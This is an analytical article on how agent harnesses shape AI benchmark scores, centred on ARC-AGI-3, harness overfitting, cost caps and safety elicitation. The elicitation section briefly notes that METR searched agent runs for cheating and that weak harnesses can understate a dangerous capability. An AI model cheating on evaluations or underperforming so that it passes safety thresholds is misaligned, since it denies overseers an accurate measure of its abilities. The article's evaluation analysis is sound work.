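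Hu's other runs fit the same pattern. The model progressed quickly in Sapphire, where it again wrote down later events before they happened, but got stuck in Crystal, where it seemed to remember only general objectives. The evidence is still only four runs by one blogger, each on a different game with a different map. As a cleaner test, Hu has proposed playing FireRed with its geography rearranged. The graphics and rules would stay the same, so a large drop in progress would be hard to explain except by the loss of the remembered map.

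### Checking a stated rule against practice

A public harness can match a description perfectly and still differ from the original run if that run broke the stated rules. For example, ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* limits each run on the semi-private set to $10,000. All twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra that ARC Prize published in September exceeded this limit. Together they cost about $358,500, when the policy would have allowed at most $120,000.

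Astra wasn't the first model to exceed the limit. On 1 June, ARC Prize announced that testing Claude Opus 4.8 had exceeded its $10,000 testing limit, and said it would introduce a hard maximum per game. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol's full evaluation at maximum effort cost close to $20,000, according to Alberto's newsletter commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

Neither ARC Prize's policy nor its report on Astra explains the discrepancy. The policy describes both harnesses used for Astra and links to that report, so it isn't simply a neglected old page. The leaderboard page also covers both harnesses and still carries a note that it shows only systems costing less than $10,000 to run.

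One possible explanation is that the limit applies only to what ARC Prize itself pays. The policy allows laboratories to donate credits for their models, and the published costs use retail prices, so ARC Prize's bill for Astra may have been much lower. However, the policy makes no exception for donated credits, and in June ARC Prize compared Opus 4.8's API costs directly with the limit.

The maximum per game may instead have replaced the limit per run. A $10,000 limit across 55 games allows an average of $182 per game, but the most expensive Astra run averaged $905. To permit that run, the maximum per game would have had to allow at least about five times as much spending as the written policy.

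ARC Prize may also make exceptions for important models without changing the text. It has reported results above a spending limit before, but it labeled them. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark within a $10,000 limit, and it separately lists an 87.5% score that used 172 times as much computing power. The Astra report gives the cost of every run but doesn't mention that the costs exceed the cap. An unannounced exception seems the most likely explanation, though only ARC Prize could confirm it.

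An outsider who followed the stated spending cap would stop Astra's Standard run at "max" effort after spending 38% of what ARC Prize spent on it, and the run at "none" effort after 20%. ARC Prize marks a task as incorrect if the model produces no output for it, so under the same rule the outsider's score could be far lower even with identical code. A replication of the Astra results should therefore take its budget from the published costs and note that this exceeds the stated cap.

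## When does the harness supply part of the solution?

A harness can satisfy every stated constraint and still do some of the work that the benchmark was meant to test. ARC Prize released a deliberately extreme example for ARC-AGI-3, its set of games without instructions. The harness replays moves recorded from human players, so the model has nothing to work out. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results, lists it at 95.3% on the 25 public games. That score is not evidence of a capable model. A harness is harder to judge when its author has studied the games and built in help that falls short of a full solution.

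### What the author had to know

One way to sort the help in a harness is by what its author needed to know about the tasks.

| Help | Example | What the author needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| General tools | A file system, a code interpreter, a log of past actions | That the task takes many steps |
| Advice about a kind of task | A note that most of the games have a timer | What the benchmark's games have in common |
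| Changes made after watching runs | A rule that prevents a mistake seen in several visible games | How agents fail on those games |
| Answers | Recorded human moves | The solutions |

*ARC-AGI-3: A New Challenge for Frontier Agentic Intelligence* (ARC Prize, 2026), which introduced the benchmark, distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Overfitting is task-specific if someone who knows the public games builds or configures a harness and then tests it on those same games. It is domain-specific if the harness contains strategies for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. ARC Prize points out that even the choice of tools can raise the score artificially. For example, a code interpreter is a general tool, but a developer may have included it after noticing that these games are easy to simulate in code.

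### How a harness comes to fit the visible tasks

Developers usually improve a harness by running it, reading the failures, changing something and running it again. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes three changes to a self-improving harness for ARC-AGI-3. One was to rebuild the full prompt only after a tool call that could change the state of the game. That rule contains no information about any game, but a developer who keeps such rules because they raise the score on visible games gradually fits the harness to those games.

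Suppose a developer notices that agents keep running out of moves because they ignore a shrinking bar at the edge of the screen, and then tells the model in the prompt that such a bar is a timer. The model no longer has to discover that rule, though it still has to solve each game. If 15 of the 25 visible games have the bar but only 5 of the 55 hidden games do, most of the improvement won't carry over to the hidden games.

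Luck can produce a similar result. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a harness, and their public scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the best version will score about 7.5 points above the average. On new games it would do no better than the other 19. This can happen even if the developer never looked at a solution, and someone who read the final prompt would find nothing suspicious.

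### The Duke harness

Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33. It then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. In the Duke University harness, the model wrote Python code to search its own history of actions. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35. ARC Prize concludes that success on games a harness's developers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

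Neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the Duke researchers worked with, although The Decoder described TR87, where the score was 97.1%, as known and BP35 as unfamiliar. Unless the team had seen TR87 in some other way, its harness raised the score by 97 points on one game it wasn't built for and didn't help on another. This is weaker evidence of overfitting than the usual account suggests.

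A better test would compare the three games the team had seen with the other 22. ARC Prize reports that the harness solved all three in about as many actions as people needed, which implies scores near 100%. The community leaderboard lists a Duke agent of the same design at 50.2% on the whole public set. If it is the same harness and model, the other 22 games averaged about 43%. The drop is large, but some of it may be because the other games were harder.

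BP35 was hard for Opus 4.6 in other harnesses too. A later Claude model, Opus 5, scored 100% on it in the harness presented in *VISTA* (2026), using 521 actions compared with 651 for the human reference. The zero in the Duke test may therefore have been due as much to the model as to the harness.

### The argument over Symbolica's prompts

On launch day, the software company Symbolica reported a score of 36.08% on the public set with Opus 4.6. The main agent in its harness left all interaction with the game to other agents, which explored, formed and tested theories, and carried out solutions. According to Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the harness completed 113 of 182 levels for $1,005, while Opus 4.6 without it scored 0.25% for $8,900. The 0.25% matches the model's official launch score, which came from the semi-private set, so the 36.08% and 0.25% scores probably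 come from different games.

In the Hacker News thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the user lairv passed on the developers' statement that the harness wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied that the harness was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. A former developer of Agentica, the kit that Symbolica used, answered that the kit was general but that any application built with it needs its own tools and instructions. This developer saw the aim as giving the agent an efficient way to play without telling it any solutions.

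These positions are compatible because Chollet was describing the finished harness, while the developer was describing the kit underneath it. The 36% score came from the finished harness, so Chollet's description is the relevant one for interpreting it. That doesn't mean the prompts contained solutions.

Symbolica averaged 34% on the three games that were public before the launch (77.59% on FT09, 17.14% on VC33 and 7.13% on LS20) and 36% on the other 22. This is some evidence against overfitting to those three games, although they could be harder than average. It doesn't address Chollet's objection, since prompts written for ARC-AGI-3 in general would help on all 25.

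A simpler harness could also do as well. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), later work by the Duke group, reports 42.4% with Opus 4.6, one agent and a prompt of about 30 lines. Symbolica's run scores 39.0% under the newer scoring rules, which let a level earn up to 115% for beating the human baseline, compared with a limit of 100% at launch.

### What PRO-LONG adds

After every action, PRO-LONG records the action's number, the level, the score, the model's plan and the resulting grid in a text log. It never shortens or summarises this log, which can grow to over 300,000 lines. The model reads only the parts it needs, which it finds with a text search or a Python program, then writes a list of up to 20 actions for the harness to carry out. In one game, Fable 5 wrote a simulator of the rules as it understood them, replayed all its earlier actions in the simulator and corrected a rule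 where the prediction didn't match the log.

Fox and colleagues tested which parts mattered by running GPT-5.5 on the public games with different tools, allowing 500 actions per game.

| Log of past actions | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | All | 24.0% |
| Yes | Reading files only | 23.1% |
| Yes | Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Yes | Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Yes | All, including writing and editing files | 41.2% |

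The model scored about the same when it had the log but couldn't search it as when it had all the tools but no log. It scored about 17 points higher when it had both the log and a way to search it. Adding separate estimates of the effects of a log and a code interpreter would therefore have badly underestimated their combined effect.

PRO-LONG's prompt also tells the model that a higher score means it has cleared a level, that most games have a step budget or timer, and that shapes on the grid may represent a player, walls or goals. The official prompt says little more than that the model is playing a game and should try to win. PRO-LONG's advice is domain-specific help in ARC Prize's sense, but it can't explain the 17 points, because the version without the log contained the same advice.

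The log also helped in NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. Fox and colleagues gave each agent five consecutive attempts and recorded the best. GPT-5.6 averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, and Kimi K3 averaged 11.3% with it and 5.1% without. In this test, only the version with the log included suggestions for analysing the game with code, which may account for part of the gain. Even so, gains on two quite different benchmarks are good evidence that a searchable log provides general help.

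Instructions written specifically for ARC-AGI-3 seem to have added much less. WorldModeler, another public harness, has helper programs, two extra agents, and a prompt of about 600 lines with instructions to build and maintain a simulator of each game. With GPT-5.5 it scored 45.1%, only about 4 points more than PRO-LONG, while using 5.8 times as many tokens. WorldModeler played each game only once, so the gap could be due to luck.

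When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, the model built a small set of programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat, moving patrols, and checking its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

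That reading is right for a comparison with people. A program can try thousands of routes through a maze without making a move, so an agent with Python can search without lowering its score. But Astra wrote the programs itself, after working out what the guards did. PRO-LONG gave it the means to search, whereas the solution in the human-replay harness came from people.

### Two near-perfect scores with Claude Opus 5

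The chip maker NVIDIA reported that its agent, AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), scored 100.00% on the public games with Claude Opus 5, completing all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. AVO was originally a coding agent for making programs run faster on graphics chips. Strands Agents, which publishes an open-source kit for building agents, also completed every level with Claude Opus 5 and scored 99.95%, according to its *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*.

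| | ARC Prize's test of Opus 5 | AVO | Strands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.16% | 100.00% | 99.95% |
| Games | 55 semi-private | 25 public | 25 public |
| Code execution | No | The agent can run code; NVIDIA doesn't say how much it did so in the games | Yes; the model wrote 734 scripts |
| Memory | No added log | Persistent record of earlier results and reasoning | Complete log of grids and actions |
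| Supervision | None | A supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck | A reminder if the model writes no action plan |
| Harness code | Public | Apparently unpublished | Public |

NVIDIA doesn't appear to have released AVO's code. It describes the design without announcing a release, and in September Strands Agents named its own public code as a key difference between the two harnesses. Outsiders therefore can't check whether AVO's prompts contain advice about the games. NVIDIA states that the agent received the available actions but no description of the rules or goals. That excludes the most obvious kind of help, but the prompts could still have included advice on how to explore.

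AVO's presentation of the games drew on VISTA, but NVIDIA wrote its own version and sent the grid as text, whereas VISTA's main setup sends an image. VISTA also scored 100% with Opus 5, using 7,542 actions. AVO used 12% fewer, which NVIDIA suggests may be due to AVO's memory, though it acknowledges that the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. Three quite different harnesses scored at or near 100%, so the scores can't show whether AVO's supervisor helped. An agent can also get a perfect score without matching the human baseline on every level, because under the newer rules extra credit on fast levels can make up for slow ones.

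Strands Agents built its harness on PRO-LONG and reused the log, the file for planned actions and the basic cycle. The code shown in its post creates a new agent for each batch of actions, so the model has to use files to recover what it learned earlier. The post describes this as the same minimal harness that developers use in production. That is true of the underlying kit, but the harness used to get the score also had tools and a prompt for this benchmark. Chollet and the Agentica developer disagreed over the same distinction.

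### Why 30.16% is the wrong baseline

Strands Agents compares its 99.95% directly with Opus 5's 30.16% and concludes that a model without a harness leaves a lot of intelligence unused. NVIDIA likewise says in its subtitle that AVO raised Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100%, although it warns in the post that the two numbers don't measure AVO's contribution.

The warning is right because ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on the semi-private games, while AVO and Strands played the public ones, which their developers could study. The reasoning effort also differed, at least for AVO. The 70-point difference therefore reflects different games, tools, memory and effort, as well as any fitting to the public set.

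Estimating how much the harness added requires Opus 5's score on the public games in the official harness. ARC Prize considers public and semi-private scores in good agreement if they are within 15 points of each other. If that held for Opus 5, its public score would be between 15% and 45%, and AVO would have added 55 to 85 points. This estimate is rough because the 15-point limit is a rule for accepting submissions rather than a measured error. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, ARC Prize publishes results for each public game, so NVIDIA or Strands Agents could calculate the actual baseline.

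GPT-5.6 Sol is a better comparison because its scores all come from the same 25 games. It scored 13.3% in the official harness, 38.3% with the memory settings OpenAI recommends, and 99.0% in *VISTA*. The harness can evidently make a large difference on these games, but it is unknown how much of the gain from 38.3% to 99.0% would remain on games that VISTA's developers couldn't see.

### Held-out tasks as a test

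The natural way to detect fitting is to run the finished harness on tasks that its developers have never seen. A lower score there isn't enough to show that the harness is overfitted, since the new tasks may be harder. The model may also have met the public tasks in training, much as Fable 5 had apparently learned FireRed's route from guides. Fox and colleagues note that two of their models came out after ARC-AGI-3 did. Running a plain harness on both sets helps with both problems, as in this invented example:

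| | Public games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harness | 25% | 20% |
| New harness | 90% | 50% |
| Gain | 65 points | 30 points |

The new harness scores 40 points lower on the held-out games than on the others. The plain harness also drops, by 5 points, which suggests that 5 of the 40 points are unrelated to the new harness. The other 35 are the part of the new harness's gain that didn't carry over to the held-out games. This calculation works less well when scores are near 100%, because a harness has little room to improve them.

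No such figures exist for AVO or Strands. The nearest evidence comes from ARC Prize's competition, which is scored on withheld games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that the leading entry as of 30 June, from Tufa Labs, had a small open model write and run Python in much the same way as the Duke harness. The method evidently works at least as well on withheld games as the other entries did, but a ranking doesn't show how much of its advantage carried over to those games.

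Held-out games are also a poor way to detect domain-specific help. ARC Prize designed its hidden games to use different mechanics, but they keep the same grid, kinds of action and division into levels. Advice about timers or how to read the grid could help on all of them and be useless for anything else. To find out whether a harness helps more generally, a developer would have to try it on a different benchmark, as Fox and colleagues did with NetHack.

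Hidden tasks also become less reliable with use, even if nobody publishes them. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that four competitions on the first ARC-AGI benchmark used the same 100 hidden tasks, and that entrants had received about 10,000 scores on them. Entrants could use each score to check whether their latest change had helped, and so fit their programs to tasks they never saw. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) added this as a candidate to its catalogue of ways benchmarks can fail. ARC Prize now tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool.

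Most developers can't run the test themselves. ARC Prize decides which entries to verify and requires open-source code, so AVO wouldn't currently qualify. ARC Prize also publishes only total scores for the hidden games, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a harness failed on a few games or did slightly worse on all of them.

### Is the public set easier or harder?

ARC Prize has given contradictory accounts of which of its game sets are harder. Its launch paper calls the public set "materially easier than the private set", and a commenter on Hacker News quoted that line to challenge Symbolica's score. The testing policy, as of November 2026, states that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones and that semi-private scores are expected to be higher.

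In the paper, "private" covers all 110 withheld games, while the policy refers only to the 55 semi-private ones. Both statements could be true if the other 55 were very hard, but this is probably not the explanation, because in June ARC Prize still called the public games easier than the semi-private ones.

It seems more likely that ARC Prize changed its view between June and November. The ARC Prize paper, written when the best models scored below 1%, explains how the designers intended the sets to differ. By November, ARC Prize had tested models that could finish nearly every game. It gives no data or reason for the new description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score on the public set in July still fitted the old one.

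Which set is easier may also depend on the player. ARC Prize reports that all ten people who tried the public game R11L solved it, but only six of twelve solved TR87. Symbolica's agent scored far higher on TR87 (69.21%) than on R11L (4.76%). The order of difficulty could even differ between weak and strong models, because a weak model's score depends mostly on the early levels and a strong model's on the hardest ones. The policy is the better guide to what ARC Prize currently expects, but neither document gives a way to convert a public score into a semi-private one.

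This uncertainty also affects one of ARC Prize's checks for leaks, which treats a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign that developers have been exposed to the semi-private games. But if the public games are harder, fitting harnesses to them would raise the lower of the two scores and narrow the gap without any leak.

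## Which comparisons between agents are valid?

Whether two agents' scores can be validly compared depends on the question being asked. Researchers compare models, and buyers compare products. Someone assessing safety needs to know the most a model could do, and a laboratory planning its next improvement needs to know whether its last gain came from the model or the harness. These questions call for different evaluation designs. The run counts below assume four models, three harnesses and one pass through the benchmark per run.

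| Question | Design | Runs | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model does better under the same interface? | Locked harness: one specified harness for every model | 4 | The harness may suit some models better than others |
| Which product works best? | Each model in its provider's own harness | 4 | Readers credit the model with what the harness did |
| What is the most a model can do? | Best harness found: try several per model, then re-run the winner | 16 | Too low if nobody tried a good harness, too high if the winner was fitted to the tasks |
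| How much comes from the model and how much from the harness? | Factorial: every model in every harness | 12, or more with repeats | The answer depends on which models and harnesses are in the grid |

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper by Zhang and colleagues, includes a small grid of scores that shows how much the choice of design can matter. The three harnesses range from a bare loop to one that checks the model's work at every step. Each score is the average percentage solved over two runs of 100 coding tasks.

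| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |
| Cost of all runs | $71 | $67 | $78 |

GPT-5.4 ranked first with the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 with the improved harness, and GLM-5.1 with the full harness. Testing with only one harness would have cost about a third as much as testing with all three, but it would not have shown that the ranking depended on the harness. An evaluator who wanted to measure the most each model could do would have chosen the full harness for all three models.

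The grid can't be used to answer the buyer's question, because none of the harnesses is a product. TNW cites a ranking that comes closer, the Coding Agent Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6 Astra scored 67 there in Codex, 3 points behind Claude Fable 5.1. That result is useful to someone choosing a coding tool, but unless Fable 5.1 also ran in Codex, the 3-point gap could come from the harnesses as easily as from the models.

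### The case for disclosing the harness

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, and among leading models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis. They conclude that scores for different models aren't comparable unless the evaluators disclose the harness, and that a valid comparison either keeps the harness fixed or varies it in a factorial design.

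Zhang and colleagues use the language of control theory to describe the harness as the controller and the model as the policy it controls, since the model receives only what the harness passes on. A better model makes fewer errors, but they say that what happens after an error depends on the harness, so no model upgrade can make up for missing feedback.

This shows that a harness can hold a model back, which is a weaker claim than the thesis. A better model can make up for much of this. In ARC Prize's minimal harness, which discards the model's private reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. In Liu and Han's coding tests, changing the model altered the outcome of about twice as many tasks as changing the harness.

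The other part of the argument uses the grid of scores by model and harness. For each model, Zhang and colleagues calculated the variance of its scores across harnesses. This averages 18.5 squared points, 7.8 times the average variance across models within a harness, which is 2.4. Both figures include the interaction between model and harness. When the interaction is separated out, the harness accounts for 88% of the variance in the grid, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%.

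These percentages depend heavily on which models and harnesses were in the grid. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with almost identical scores on a coding leaderboard (44.6 to 45.4) and included one deliberately bare harness. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in every harness, the variance across models would have been more than five times the variance across harnesses. The thesis covers only models of similar ability, so it excludes such cases. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no firm test of similar ability, and that harnesses affect scores on the leaderboard they used, as they do on any other.

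They also count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, each between two models in two harnesses. Six is the highest number possible with three models and three harnesses, but if the models were equally good and luck alone decided their order in each harness, all six reversals would appear about 47% of the time.

Whether luck could explain the reversals depends on how much scores vary between runs. The two runs of each pairing never differed by more than 1 point. If that is the normal variation, most of the reversals are real, at least on these 100 tasks. But measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues on the full benchmark suggest that two runs of 100 tasks would typically differ by about 4 points. Such close agreement in all nine pairings is hard to explain if the runs were independent. The whole grid cost only $216, so an independent repeat would be worthwhile.

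*How good is your harness?*, an analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, reaches a more moderate estimate. It statistically separates the effect of the harness from that of the model and finds that choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model. It also finds that some harnesses work better with some models than with others.

The recommendation to disclose the harness holds even if the thesis is false, because leading models are often within a few points of each other and even a harness effect of 5 points is enough to put the wrong one ahead. Zhang and colleagues recognise that disclosure may not stop a laboratory from choosing the harness that makes its model look best. The laboratory could try ten harnesses, report only the best result, and still fully describe the harness it used.

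### Can a locked harness be neutral?

A locked harness treats every model the same way, but companies train their models for different interfaces. OpenAI's Chat Completions is the obvious common choice because nearly every provider offers a compatible version, but using it can lower scores. In measurements cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI reported up to 3% better results on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface, and MiniMax reported a difference of 23 points on τ-bench with its own. OpenAI also says that its models scored surprisingly low on ARC-AGI-3 and at least one earlier public benchmark because a generic harness dropped their reasoning.

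Standardizing on a commercial harness would make this worse. Zhu and colleagues point out that companies tune products such as Claude Code and Codex for their own models, so running a competitor's model there measures how well it works with software designed for another model. They suggest using a general-purpose harness such as smolagents instead. They compare this to a wind tunnel, which keeps the air the same so that any difference between two tests comes from the wing, even though it doesn't reproduce real flight.

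The analogy also shows the problem with relying on one harness. Engineers design some wings for low speeds and others for high speeds, so a tunnel that runs at only one speed will favour one kind. A general-purpose harness can unintentionally favour some models in the same way, as ARC Prize found when its original prompt led GPT and Gemini models to leave themselves no notes.

Evaluators can run every model in several locked harnesses. They should choose harnesses that differ in important respects, such as memory and tools, before seeing any scores. If model A leads in all of them, its lead probably doesn't depend on the harness. If the order changes, the evaluators should report that, since an average would hide it. The number of runs rises in proportion to the number of harnesses. Zhang and colleagues recommend using at least two models and two harnesses, with everything else held constant.

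Evaluators can also publish two labelled results per model, as ARC Prize now does with its Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. Producing both results for Astra at maximum effort cost about $43,000. Readers can use the Standard results to compare models, but comparing two Provider Adapter results is closer to comparing products.

Epoch AI similarly considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products for measuring the most that agents can currently do. It advises against tailoring a harness to each model in a comparison, because the evaluator may end up improving the harness until the score looks right.

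Locked harnesses also need maintenance. Zhu and colleagues propose numbering the versions and not directly comparing scores across them. Some older models drop out when a new version is introduced. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before it changed its tasks and evaluation software. Some of the others were no longer available, and some of the oldest would have needed a different way of calling tools. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, so the old figures are still a rough guide for the models that were not re-estimated.

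Zhu and colleagues also suggest that researchers could use their own harnesses and get directly comparable scores, provided they all follow the same rules for calling the model, running tools and storing memory. That seems too optimistic, because two such harnesses could still have different prompts and stopping rules, and either difference can change a score.

### Comparing ARC-AGI-3 scores

The ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026 can be compared in valid ways and in invalid ways that look just as natural. In the table, "notes only" means the model could carry forward only what it wrote in its visible replies, and "full memory" means the harness retained the model's private reasoning and used compaction.

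| Model | Harness | Task set | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's, July (notes only) | Semi-private | Max | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's, July (notes only) | Public | Max | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's (full memory) | Public | Max | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's, July | Semi-private | High | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard (notes only) | Semi-private | Max | 62.7% |
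| GPT-6 Astra | Standard (notes only) | Semi-private | High | 54.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter (full memory) | Semi-private | Max | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter (full memory) | Semi-private | High | 99.9% |

Two scores are easiest to interpret when their rows differ in only one column. Astra's 62.7% and 98.6% differ only in the harness, so the 36 points between them measure what full memory adds for Astra. The 25 points between Sol's 13.3% and 38.3% measure the same effect on the public games. Sol's 7.8% and 13.3% differ only in the task set, so the semi-private games were harder for Sol in that harness.

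The runs that gave Astra 62.7% and Sol 7.8% differed only in the model, provided that ARC Prize made no important change to its harness between July and September. The 55-point gap is more than seven standard errors, even assuming the greatest possible variation between runs.

Comparing Astra's 54.8% with Opus 5's 30.16% is reasonable but less certain. Both rows use "high" effort, but that setting may not mean the same amount of thinking at OpenAI as at Anthropic. It is also unclear whether Claude's interface kept Opus 5's reasoning between moves.

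Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% differ in model, harness and effort, so nobody can tell from these two scores how much of the 92-point gap is due to the newer model. The other results give part of the answer. In effect they fill three of the four cells of the smallest factorial design:

| | Notes only | Full memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No published score |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

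Changing the model adds 55 points to Sol's 7.8%, adding full memory adds another 36, and lowering the effort from "max" to "high" adds about 1 more. But these amounts could depend on the order of the changes. If memory came first and raised Sol's score by 25 points, as it did on the public games, Sol would reach about 33%, and changing the model would add 66 points. Testing Sol in the Provider Adapter on the semi-private games would show whether the order matters.

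Whichever order one prefers, the mixed comparison overstates the improvement. It makes Astra's score look almost 13 times as high as Sol's, but in the minimal harness it is 8 times as high.

### How the mixed comparison spread

TNW reports that the 99.9% and 7.8% figures were widely presented together, including in its own launch coverage, which didn't mention the harness. It also admits that its follow-up article said Astra had reached human parity on the same basis. In its correction, TNW gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison and still calls that an enormous jump.

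The human-parity claim is better supported than the comparison with Sol, as long as one specifies the harness. ARC Prize found that Astra, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This result doesn't extend to the Standard harness, where Astra lost more than a third of the possible score.

ARC Prize published both results and named the harnesses on the day Astra launched, so a lack of disclosure wasn't the cause. On 3 September, the trade magazine *R&D World* reported the results correctly in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026), which explained that the 62.7% came from the provider-neutral harness. Elsewhere, the number circulated without any mention of the harness.

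This mistake is easy to make with ARC Prize's own results list because it doesn't show which harness produced each score. If the harness were added to the model's name, as in "GPT-6 (Provider Adapter)", people would be less likely to leave it out.

Even a careful writer can miss a difference in tasks. The TNW article that corrects the Astra comparison also compares Opus 5's score of 30.2% with the model's score in NVIDIA's harness, although the two scores are from different sets of games.

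Scores in launch announcements can also change within hours. According to TNW, the magazine *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's post about Astra and found that five figures had changed. Sol's score on ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which reflected a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, and this made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 98.6% in an advance draft and 99.99% in the published post. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. Anyone quoting such a figure should record when they read it.

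### Why a low score doesn't show that an ability is absent

Safety assessments often ask whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks. Here the score in an average harness matters less than the best score anyone could get, because an attacker is free to build a better harness than the evaluator's. In the notation used earlier, the quantity of interest is

C(M) = max over H of f(M, H, E, B, G)

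Nobody can try every harness, so C(M) is unknown. Apart from luck, the score in any one harness is a lower bound on it. A genuine success therefore shows that the model has the ability, but a failure shows only that this harness wasn't enough.

Astra's results show how far below the maximum a lower bound can be. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% in the Standard harness and 98.0% with full memory. Suppose ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous ability, and a laboratory had decided to add safeguards to any model that scored above 50%. If the laboratory had tested Astra only at low effort in the Standard harness, it would have released the model without safeguards.

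A locked harness is therefore a poor basis for a safety threshold, however good it is for ranking models. Evaluators have to search for the conditions in which a model does best, a process called elicitation. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes one such search. METR usually measures time horizons with two of its own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts and receives the result. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, further copies rate the proposals, and the harness carries out the highest-rated one.

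Sceptics had suggested that METR's estimates were too low because commercial harnesses, with far more engineering behind them, would do better. METR tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then comparing the results with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

METR checked whether the differences could be due to chance by using a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the original data and recalculates the result for each. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what you'd expect if the two harnesses were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of samples, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

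Before accepting these results, METR checked whether something other than the model's ability was keeping the scores down. It read transcripts from tasks on which the commercial harness had done much worse. The grader had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. It also searched the runs for cheating. Claude Code's score still seemed to be rising as Opus 4.5 approached its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with a limit of 32 million, which barely changed the preliminary time horizon.

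GPT-5 in Codex still often ended a run by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. On one task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code several times used most of them on a script that never printed the answers. METR thinks that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, could improve performance moderately. It also says that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better there, though it doubts that the time horizon would more than double.

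METR concludes that the choice of harness makes no huge difference for these two models. The evidence supports that, but it doesn't show that the harnesses are equivalent, and the models could still do much better than METR's estimate with the best possible harness. The result may not apply to other abilities. The memory settings mattered so much for Astra when it was learning an unfamiliar game over hundreds of moves, which is quite different from most programming tasks.

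METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so METR takes its main estimate for each model from the harness where it seems to do better. This is sensible for estimating the most each model can do, but using these estimates to decide which model is better would mean comparing models run in different harnesses.

Since testing can't establish a model's maximum capability, an argument that the model is safe needs other evidence. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also relied on the model's reasoning traces and on what OpenAI told it about the model's training, expected capabilities and elicitation. The traces can show whether a model failed because it lacked an idea or because a tool broke. OpenAI knows most about how to get good results from its models, but it has an interest in the outcome.

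METR also left a margin by extrapolating the trend in time horizons aggressively over the next six months. It judged that further development would still pose low risk in the scenarios it considered, unless the trend broke sharply. If a considerably stronger model would be low-risk, the current model probably is too, even in a somewhat better harness than METR's. The margin would not cover a jump as large as Astra's, from 17.5% to 98%.

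### Checking two scores

A reader who sees two scores side by side can check them in this order:

1. **Tasks.** Did both agents attempt the same version of the same task set? If not, the gap may come from the tasks, and the only remedy is a score for one of the agents on the other's tasks.
2. **Harness.** Are the name, version and memory settings the same? If they differ, the scores compare two agents as wholes and not two models.
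3. **Budget.** Look for the limits on tokens, money, turns and time, the number of attempts and the effort setting.
4. **Grader.** Both scores should follow the same rules for timeouts, missing tasks and cheating, and use the same human baseline if there is one.
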